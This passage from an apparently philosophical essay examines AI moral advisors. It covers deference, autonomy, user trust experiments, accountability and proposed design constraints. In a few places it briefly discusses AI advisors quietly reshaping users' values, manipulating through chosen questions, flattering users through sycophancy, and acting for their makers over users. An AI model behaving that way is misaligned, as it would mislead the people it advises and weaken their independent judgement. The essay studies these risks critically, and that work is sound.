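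When the evidence is inconclusive, Lang wants the system to leave its models as they are and wait for more evidence. Until then, the system will keep advising the user by her old values, so waiting in effect favors those values in every undecided case.

The philosopher Matthieu Queloz objects that personalized systems in general try to predict what a person has to decide for themselves. Lang accepts that nobody can delegate the decision about what to care about, but replies that co-reasoning leaves it with the user. This is close to the Synthese proposal, in which the actual self chooses. But Lang's system keeps records, unlike an imaginary line of ideal selves. After the vegetarian has chosen, the system still has to judge whether to believe her, and its judgement affects the advice she gets the next day.

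### One procedure for many users

A person who thinks about her ideal selves can pick a method of idealizing and drop it when it goes wrong, but users of an AI advisor mostly get the method its designers chose. Lang considers letting each user decide how the system should tell genuine changes in values from lapses, and finds that this is self-defeating. Suppose Callard has an advisor that uses her own theory, and she then gives up that theory. The advisor must judge whether her change of mind is genuine. If it uses the theory to conclude that the change is genuine, it can no longer rely on the theory, which was its basis for that conclusion. So developers have to build in some account of how values change, and they face Carlsmith's question about what justifies that account.

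To illustrate the decision they would face, suppose that a million users each report one change of values in a year, and that 800,000 are genuine and 200,000 are lapses. On a strict setting, the advisor resists 20% of the genuine changes and accepts 10% of the lapses. On a lenient setting, it resists 5% of the genuine changes and accepts 50% of the lapses.

| Setting | Genuine changes resisted | Lapses accepted | Total mistakes |
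|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 160,000 | 20,000 | 180,000 |
| Lenient | 40,000 | 100,000 | 140,000 |

The lenient setting makes fewer mistakes, but the strict one would still be better if helping someone abandon an ideal she still holds were more than one and a half times as bad as pressing her to keep one she has outgrown. Testing the system's accuracy cannot show whether it is that much worse. Letting users choose the setting would help some of them, though those most likely to lapse might also be the most likely to choose the lenient one.

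Human advisors make these mistakes too, but different advisors make different ones. A woman with a strict sister and an easygoing friend can listen to both. Lang argues that many personalized advisors would be less dangerous than a single system that promoted one set of values. This is true of the values, but if the advisors all came from one company, they would share a standard for deciding which changes in a user's ideals to believe. A million users might then find it equally hard, or equally easy, to leave their old ideals behind.

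The advice can also change the person it is meant to help, as with the man whose advisor kept telling him he would love opera. Suppose that the professor's advisor gives a little too much weight to his ambition, so it often asks him about the laboratory and shows him interviews with scientists who run large ones. Six months later he is more ambitious, and the system's description of him has become accurate. If it had started by overrating his attachment to his friends, it might have suggested more dinners, and he might have grown more attached to them, making that description accurate instead. In either case, the AI would have chosen the order and medium in which he learned the facts, probably without anyone intending it to.

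Lang replies that influence is unavoidable and partly the purpose of an advisor, since advice that affected nobody would be pointless. Advertisers, politicians and relatives already shape what people want, often without asking, whereas a user at least consents to her advisor and can monitor it. That is fair, although Lang admits that the user may find it hard to predict how a system tailored to her will behave. But in co-reasoning, the AI that encouraged the professor's new enthusiasm for moving also helps to decide whether that enthusiasm is really his own, which a friend who talked him into moving doesn't usually get to do.

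Designers could separate the two jobs. A second system that had taken no part in the earlier conversations could question the professor about his change of mind, though if it had the same training it might share the first one's bias. Before giving any advice, the advisor could also ask him to write down in his own words what he cared about, then show him what he had written before he signed the contract. He would see how much his views had changed and could ask how much of that change was due to the advisor. The comparison wouldn't prove that his earlier self was right, because he might have learned a good deal since then.

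## Following an AI's advice and judging for oneself

Lonnie's ideal self, Lonnie-Plus, wants Lonnie to want clear fluids. On Railton's theory, this makes the fluids good for Lonnie even if Lonnie never hears about it. Railton was defining a person's good, so he did not need to say how people should respond when an AI tells them what their ideal selves would want.

Suppose Nadia discovers that a colleague with heavy debts has been inflating his expense claims. She asks an AI whether to report him, and it tells her to talk to him privately first. She might reason as follows:

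1. I should do whatever an ideal advisor would tell me to do.
2. This system tells me to talk to him first.
3. So I should talk to him first.

The argument also needs the premise that the system's answer matches what an ideal advisor would say. Evidence for that is much harder to get about moral questions than about Nadia's tastes. Even with such evidence, she might have no idea why she should talk to her colleague first. Philosophers call it deference when someone believes or acts on a moral verdict because an advisor gave it, without understanding the reasons for it.

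People defer to others on most things without embarrassment. Nobody thinks less of Lonnie for drinking a rehydration solution without knowing how it works. Deferring on moral questions seems stranger. If Nadia reported her colleague and the only reason she could give him was that a program had recommended it, he might feel she had treated him badly, even if the program was right.

### Fewer mistakes

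The best reason to defer is that the advisor may be right more often. Suppose Nadia would judge 70 out of 100 such cases correctly on her own, and the AI would judge 90 correctly. If she always deferred, she would make 10 mistakes instead of 30. If she followed the AI only when its reasons convinced her, she might catch six of its 10 mistakes but wrongly reject 15 of its 90 correct answers, which would leave her with 19 mistakes. Many of the nine extra mistakes would harm other people, so her wish to use her own judgement doesn't obviously excuse them.

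Some people also know that their judgement is unreliable in a particular way. Giubilini and Savulescu cite research showing that racist intuitions often distort the judgements of people committed to equality. A manager who suspects this of himself has some reason to trust a well-tested system over his own impression of a job candidate.

Nobody has figures like Nadia's for real moral questions, though, and an AI's mistakes may follow a pattern. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that researchers found large language models consistently favoured inaction over action in moral dilemmas and tended to answer "no" more often than "yes". A model with this habit might answer "no" when Nadia asks whether to report her colleague, and "no" again when she asks whether to keep quiet. If she deferred to the first answer she got, her decision would depend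 on how she had worded the question. If millions of people deferred to similar models, they would all lean towards doing nothing in the same cases.

### What someone who defers misses

In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) contrast deference with what they call inspiration. If Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining, she takes his word for it. If he points at the window instead, she sees the rain for herself. She has the same belief either way, but if she later finds out that Rahij often lies, this gives her reason to doubt it only in the first case.

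Alison Hills argues that people can get moral knowledge from an authority but have to form moral understanding for themselves. Someone who knows only that she shouldn't steal from a friend may not know what to do when the case is slightly different, for example when the friend has forgotten lending her money. If she understands why stealing is wrong, she can work it out.

Robert Howell's objection concerns character. A man who becomes a vegan solely because a philosopher friend tells him to may behave exactly as a compassionate person would, but not out of compassion. Iskra Fileva thinks people owe it to one another to use their own judgement, because a community works out its moral views together and members who never use theirs are free-riding on those who do. If everyone defers, nobody is left to notice the AI's 10 mistakes counted above.

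Relying on an AI's advice could also weaken people's moral skills. Drivers who rely on navigation apps learn their way around a new city more slowly than those who don't. Losing the ability to read a map may not matter much if the apps keep working. Following the philosopher Shannon Vallor, Landes and his co-authors think moral skills are different because they are valuable in themselves, not only for the decisions they produce.

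These are good reasons not to defer habitually, but weaker reasons not to defer once. The angry squash player shows good judgement when he lets a calm friend decide whether he should go near his opponent. The new vegan may also come to understand his friend's reasons after a year of cooking without meat. The argument from character also depends partly on what an advisor is for. Landes and colleagues are interested in moral enhancement, which they think requires better motives, so an advisor that gets people to act well without improving their motives fails by their standard. Nadia's colleague may care more about what she does than about whether her character improves.

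### Whether an advisor can increase autonomy

Giubilini and Savulescu claim that their artificial moral advisor would respect and even enhance people's autonomy. When someone acts against her own principles because she is rushed or biased, she isn't governing herself very well. An advisor that works from those principles would help her do what she already thinks she should, and she would remain free to ignore it.

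They also think an external device has an advantage over a drug that alters moral dispositions. A woman who took a drug to become more empathetic would have to judge the result with the mind the drug had changed, whereas she could judge a device's advice from the outside. They admit that this doesn't completely solve the problem, because she would judge the advice by the same principles she had given the device.

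Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, argue that this proposal misunderstands how people make moral judgements. They draw on existing research in moral psychology and did not test an advisor. According to that research, people's priorities vary with how someone describes a situation, what they have recently experienced and what options they have. Watching a video of George Floyd's murder, for example, might change how much weight a person gives to racial justice. On this view, people don't have one stable set of values that they occasionally fail to apply, and Liu and colleagues conclude that there is no bias-free moment at which a user could enter her true values. They also regard these shifts in priorities as useful, because people have to respond to situations that no fixed ranking anticipated.

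Their second argument is that deciding whether to accept the advice is itself a moral judgement, affected by the same biases that the advisor was supposed to correct. People tend to accept information that suits their existing views and look for faults in the rest, and more education doesn't change this. Liu and colleagues therefore expect users to follow only the advice they like. If the system learned from these reactions, it would gradually offer more of what users liked, and they would become more confident in whatever prejudices they started with.

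They also recall Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a young man who can't decide whether to go to war or stay with his mother. If he consults a priest, he probably already knows which way that priest leans, so he has partly chosen the answer by choosing whom to ask. Someone who asks an AI whose values she has set herself is in a similar position. She can't hand over responsibility for the decision either, because she chose to ask the AI and to follow its advice.

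Finally, Liu and colleagues raise an ancient puzzle about criteria. To tell good moral advice from bad, a person must already know what good advice is, so she hardly needs an advisor. This argument is too strong, because many people who could never solve a crossword clue can see that an answer is right once they are given it. Similarly, Nadia may not have thought of talking to her colleague before reporting him, but she may recognize at once that it would be fairer.

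The argument from unstable values is stronger, though it applies most clearly to an advisor with a fixed list of principles. Liu and colleagues wrote before ChatGPT appeared, and later designs such as Lang's update their model of the user as she changes. These updates don't solve the problem of motivated acceptance and may even make it worse, because a system that is easy to revise is also easy to train to agree with its user.

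Liu and colleagues disagree most deeply with Giubilini and Savulescu about what autonomy is. They deny that an advisor working from a user's own values lets her advise herself. In their view, an expert with "a transient and noisy snapshot" of her values is advising her, and if she follows its advice she is not governing herself in Kant's sense. This seems right if she obeys without thinking. But a woman who asks a friend to remind her of her resolution to drink less doesn't lose her autonomy when the friend speaks up, even if the friend remembers the resolution imperfectly. A user's autonomy probably depends on whether she would notice if the advice no longer fitted her and could then do something about it.

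### Pointing at the window

Landes and colleagues recommend building "inspiration machines", which help users think a question through, instead of "authority machines", which issue verdicts for users to follow. Their favoured example is Lara and Deckers's Socratic assistant. The form of a system's output doesn't determine which kind of machine it is. A diner who is asked "Are you sure you want to order the steak?" may hear an instruction to choose something else. If she is told instead that the steak is the right choice because it will give her the most pleasure, she may realize how weak that reason is.

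An advantage of inspiration is that the speaker needn't be an expert or even sincere. In another of their examples, Rahij always jokes that Sonja has messed up the statistics in her latest paper. One day the joke makes her think back over her analysis, and she finds a real mistake. In the same way, a person could learn something from an AI without first settling whether it understands morality.

But Sonja usually laughs and forgets about it. If Billy, who is trained in statistics, asks whether she ran the right tests, she goes back and checks. So an inspiration machine still needs enough credibility that its users think about what it produces, but not so much that they stop thinking and defer to it. It isn't clear that a designer can strike this balance for millions of users, especially since many of them turn to an AI because they want to think less.

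Koralus (2025) argues in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* that people face a dilemma. Modern life presents them with more choices than they can handle, so without help they may lose agency, the ability to act effectively. But if they let AI systems frame their choices, they may lose autonomy, which he understands as ownership of their judgements.

He doubts that benevolent steering solves the problem. A nudge changes what people choose without removing any options, as when an employer enrols its staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. AI could tailor nudges to each person and apply them to almost every decision. But if one shopper sees a warning about sugar and another doesn't, they have no shared experience to discuss, and the public will find it hard to notice the nudging or object to it. Nudges also rely on somebody's model of how the world works. People who rarely encounter the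 options that the model rules out have little chance to discover that it is out of date.

Koralus's alternative depends on what makes a change of mind one's own. He thinks people naturally aim for judgements that would survive a suitable range of questions, a state he calls erotetic equilibrium. Suppose a hungry man in a hurry is about to use an app to order fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby. He would make the same choice if he considered his health and the delivery time. Then the app shows him what is most popular in his area, and he orders that because he is afraid of missing out, a reason he would reject after a minute's thought. The app has moved him away from a judgement he would have stood by, even though it showed him nothing false and removed none of his options.

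By contrast, if a question helps him reach a judgement that he would stand by, that judgement is his own even though someone else asked the question. Koralus takes as his model a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that a student has faced the main difficulties with her view without trying to convert her to his. The two may still disagree at the end, and she may never find out what he thinks.

This is like an ideal advisor theory with a more modest idealization. The hungry man needs only a judgement that would hold up against the questions that matter, not complete knowledge. Koralus also limits which questions matter. Someone enjoying dinner with friends isn't irrational for not asking whether another table has even lovelier friends. A person can hope to meet this standard, and she would still be recognizably herself if she did.

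The difficulty is deciding which questions matter. Koralus leaves this to communities of people who care about the truth, and he would let each user choose which communities to join. But if Nadia's advisor draws its questions from a community of auditors, it will probably ask about the company's losses, and if it draws them from a community of social workers, it may ask how her colleague got into debt. She might reach a stable judgement either way, and the two judgements might conflict. Koralus also warns that questions can manipulate people as effectively as statements can. He therefore requires the system itself to seek the truth, but if the system is a skilful manipulator, the user can't easily tell that it isn't doing so.

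### Trust and influence

Experiments suggest that people are wary of AI moral advice but follow it anyway. Myers and Everett (2025) found that people expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian than human ones, that is, more willing to recommend whatever does the most good overall even if it harms someone. According to the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, people also trust artificial advisors less when they give utilitarian advice. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that participants preferred human advisors to AI ones even when both gave the same advice.

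A much larger study, *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), covered 6,896 participants in 12 countries. They too generally trusted human advisors more than AI ones, particularly when the advice was utilitarian. But they tended to move their moral judgements towards the AI's advice. They did so most when the advice was deontological, meaning that it followed rules such as not harming one person to help others.

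In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) found a similar gap between trust and influence. Participants in the first of their three studies rated human advisors as more trustworthy than language models, yet the two were equally persuasive in everyday dilemmas. So if someone says she doesn't trust AI on moral questions, that is only weak evidence that it won't change her mind.

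Someone who changes their mind after hearing advice may have been persuaded by a good argument in it rather than deferring to the adviser. In the third study, which addressed this distinction, participants talked to a language model that gave good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons for its recommendation. The advice was no more persuasive with good reasons than with none, though absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. Landes, Francis and Everett conclude that users defer one response at a time, accepting advice that seems good enough.

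That is the natural reading, but a bare recommendation could also work like Rahij pointing at the window. Someone who hears "talk to him first" may see why that would be fairer without further argument. A study could test which is happening by giving participants a related dilemma a week later, without the AI. They should do better on it than people who had received no advice if they had understood the reasons, but no better if they had only deferred.

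People's trust may also depend on an advisor's manner. Dolan (2026), in *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, reports a study in which trust depended on how well the AI's communication style suited the severity of the situation. A designer can adjust a system's tone without improving its advice.

### Agreement with her decision, agreement with her values

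An advisor that suits its user may agree with what she would decide, with the values behind her decision, or with both. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate these. First, 121 people in the United States and Britain completed a standard 21-item questionnaire about their values. Each participant then read eight everyday dilemmas that each set one value against another. Three chatbots replied to each dilemma, and the participant chose the one she would want to ask if she faced a similar decision.

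In one dilemma, someone has to choose between a friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. If a participant's questionnaire showed that she valued kindness above achievement, the researchers treated going to the party as the decision her values favoured. The three chatbots then gave her these replies:

| Advice | Reason given | How often participants chose this type |
|---|---|---|
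| Go to the party | Being there shows that you care about your friend | 31% |
| Go to the party | It will strengthen your reputation | 29% |
| Stay at home and prepare | Caring for your friend also means not overextending yourself | 40% |

The percentages cover all eight dilemmas. Participants most often chose the advisor that used the participant's own values to argue for the option those values didn't seem to favour. Its lead over each of the other two advisors was statistically significant, but the difference between those two was not. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want an advisor to show them an alternative in terms of what they already care about. This would be encouraging for anyone who fears that users want only agreement.

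The results could also mean that participants ignored the reasons and picked an advisor that recommended what they wanted to do. Park and colleagues inferred "the decision her values favoured" from the questionnaire and didn't ask the participant what she would do. A kind person may still want to stay at home and prepare. If participants wanted the unexpected option 40% of the time, the third advisor would get 40% of the choices and the first two would split the rest evenly, with 30% each, which is almost exactly what happened. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may not match people's own decisions. Asking each participant for her decision before showing her the replies would help to settle the question.

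In the second part of the experiment, participants considered using the same advisors for new tasks, without seeing what the advisors would say. Their preference for the third advisor weakened, and they did not reliably favor any of the three. Participants could now also decline all three, and did so in 12% of cases when the advisor would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it would act for them.

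The comparison between consulting an AI and letting it act is the most useful, because both involved the same six tasks, including an apology, a donation to charity and the screening of job candidates. Refusals to let an AI draft a message rose from 16% in the third of the sample with the weakest preferences between competing values to 41% in the third with the strongest. Even an advisor that matched a participant's decision and reasons did not necessarily get her permission to act. All these choices were hypothetical, however, and people may behave differently when an AI offers to save them an hour's work.

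### Who answers for the advice

If Nadia had asked her sister what to do and things had gone badly, she could have asked her sister to explain her reasoning. Her sister might have defended the advice or apologized, and would probably have been more careful next time. Bertina and Shakeri (2026) argue in *Irresponsible Counselors* that advice from large language models lacks this accountability. The user feels that she is talking to a single, understanding counsellor, but no such person exists to answer for the advice. Responsibility is spread among the model's developers, the company providing the service, regulators and the user herself, and each can blame the others.

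Bertina and Shakeri trace part of the problem to how the models work. A language model on its own keeps no memory of earlier conversations, so its promise never to repeat a mistake is empty. Companies can add a memory, but then the apparent continuity comes from a database, not from anyone who has learned a lesson. Their argument is mainly conceptual, and they say much of it still needs testing.

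Howe and others showed participants ChatGPT's answers to 50 personal dilemmas from newspaper advice columns, next to the columnists' answers. Participants rated ChatGPT's answers as more balanced, more empathetic and better overall, yet preferred to take their own problems to a human. They may have wanted an advisor who can be held responsible for the advice, or they may have preferred a human out of habit.

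The argument doesn't show that responsibility has to disappear. A patient in a large hospital may never learn which of a dozen people made a mistake, but she can complain to the hospital, and it may have to compensate her. Governments could make AI companies liable in a similar way, though this would do more to provide compensation than explanation. Nadia's colleague wants to know why she reported him, not to get money from a software company, and she is the only person who can tell him. If she deferred, she has no answer of her own to give and no advisor she could ask to come and explain. Since nobody else can answer for the advice, she has a further reason to understand it before she acts.

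### Four constraints on an AI advisor

These arguments and experiments support four constraints on how such a system should work, though each has drawbacks. An advisor that did not meet the constraints would be open to objections much like those philosophers raised against the ideal self.

The advisor should give reasons that the user can check. Without them, she is in the same position as Joe when galaxy Joe tells him which world to choose. Nadia's advisor might point out that her company lets staff repay wrongful claims without punishment if they come forward within a month, and show her the relevant part of the policy. Adding reasons may not be enough, since in the experiment by Landes, Francis and Everett, good reasons made no difference to how persuasive the advice was. A designer should therefore test whether users can apply the reasons to a new case on their own.

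Some correct advice will fail this test. Shemmer's bigot, for example, couldn't have seen beforehand why losing his prejudice would improve his life. An advisor could still give such advice and say that it can't support it, but many users would sensibly ignore it. In the imaginary figures for Nadia, she made nine more mistakes in 100 cases by judging the reasons for herself than she would have made by deferring.

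The advisor should show when a verdict depends on how one ranks several values, as in the professor's choice between Harvard and Los Angeles. Liu and colleagues give the example of IBM's Watson system, which recommended cancer treatments only by how long patients would survive free of disease. It couldn't take account of a patient who cared more about spending her last summer at home. A single value can also support both options, as in the birthday dilemma, so it would not be enough to list each value with one option it supports.

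Showing disagreement takes time and adds to the burden of choice that worries Koralus. It can also make a settled question look open. For example, a man who asks whether to hide evidence that his brother assaulted someone doesn't need a balanced survey of loyalty and justice. The designer has to decide which disagreements are reasonable enough to show, and users will disagree about that decision.

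The third constraint is to leave the decision with the user. An ideal self who doesn't care about the actual self is a problem for a theory, but it can't hurt anyone because it has desires and no power to act on them. An AI system that can send messages or spend money can do damage if it doesn't serve the user's interests, or if it serves its maker's interests better. The rise in refusals from 12% to 38% suggests that people already distinguish between asking an AI for advice and letting it act.

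But leaving the decision with the user lets her make a bad one, and she may reject the advice she needs. The depressed man can still cancel his evening with friends. She may also have control in name only. Someone who approves 30 drafted emails in two minutes hasn't really decided to send any of them. An advisor could reduce this risk by asking for her judgement before giving its view, as Lara and Deckers's assistant does, though people in a hurry will find this annoying and may switch to a product that doesn't ask.

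Finally, the user should be able to correct the advisor. If she can't, it may keep relying on a picture of her that is outdated or was never accurate, and its advice will seem as alien to her as that of any ideal self. But she could also keep correcting it until it agrees with her, which would add to the sycophancy that training already encourages. It helps to distinguish corrections that give the system information about the user from those that only ask for a different answer. If Nadia says, "You have misread me, I don't care what my boss thinks," the system should normally use that information. When a correction changes the advice, the system could show her the old and new versions together so that she can see the effect. In Lang's co-reasoning, the system also asks for her reasons.

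Some corrections should also reach someone at the company who has the authority to act on them. Otherwise, if the advisor keeps telling people in Nadia's position to stay silent about fraud, one user's complaint will change only her own copy. Having a person review complaints would supply some of the answerability that Bertina and Shakeri find missing. But the company would have to keep records that its staff can read, and Koralus thinks that a system people reason with needs enough privacy to protect freedom of thought. Nadia's conversation contains her doubts about her employer and details of her colleague's debts, which he never agreed to let anyone read.
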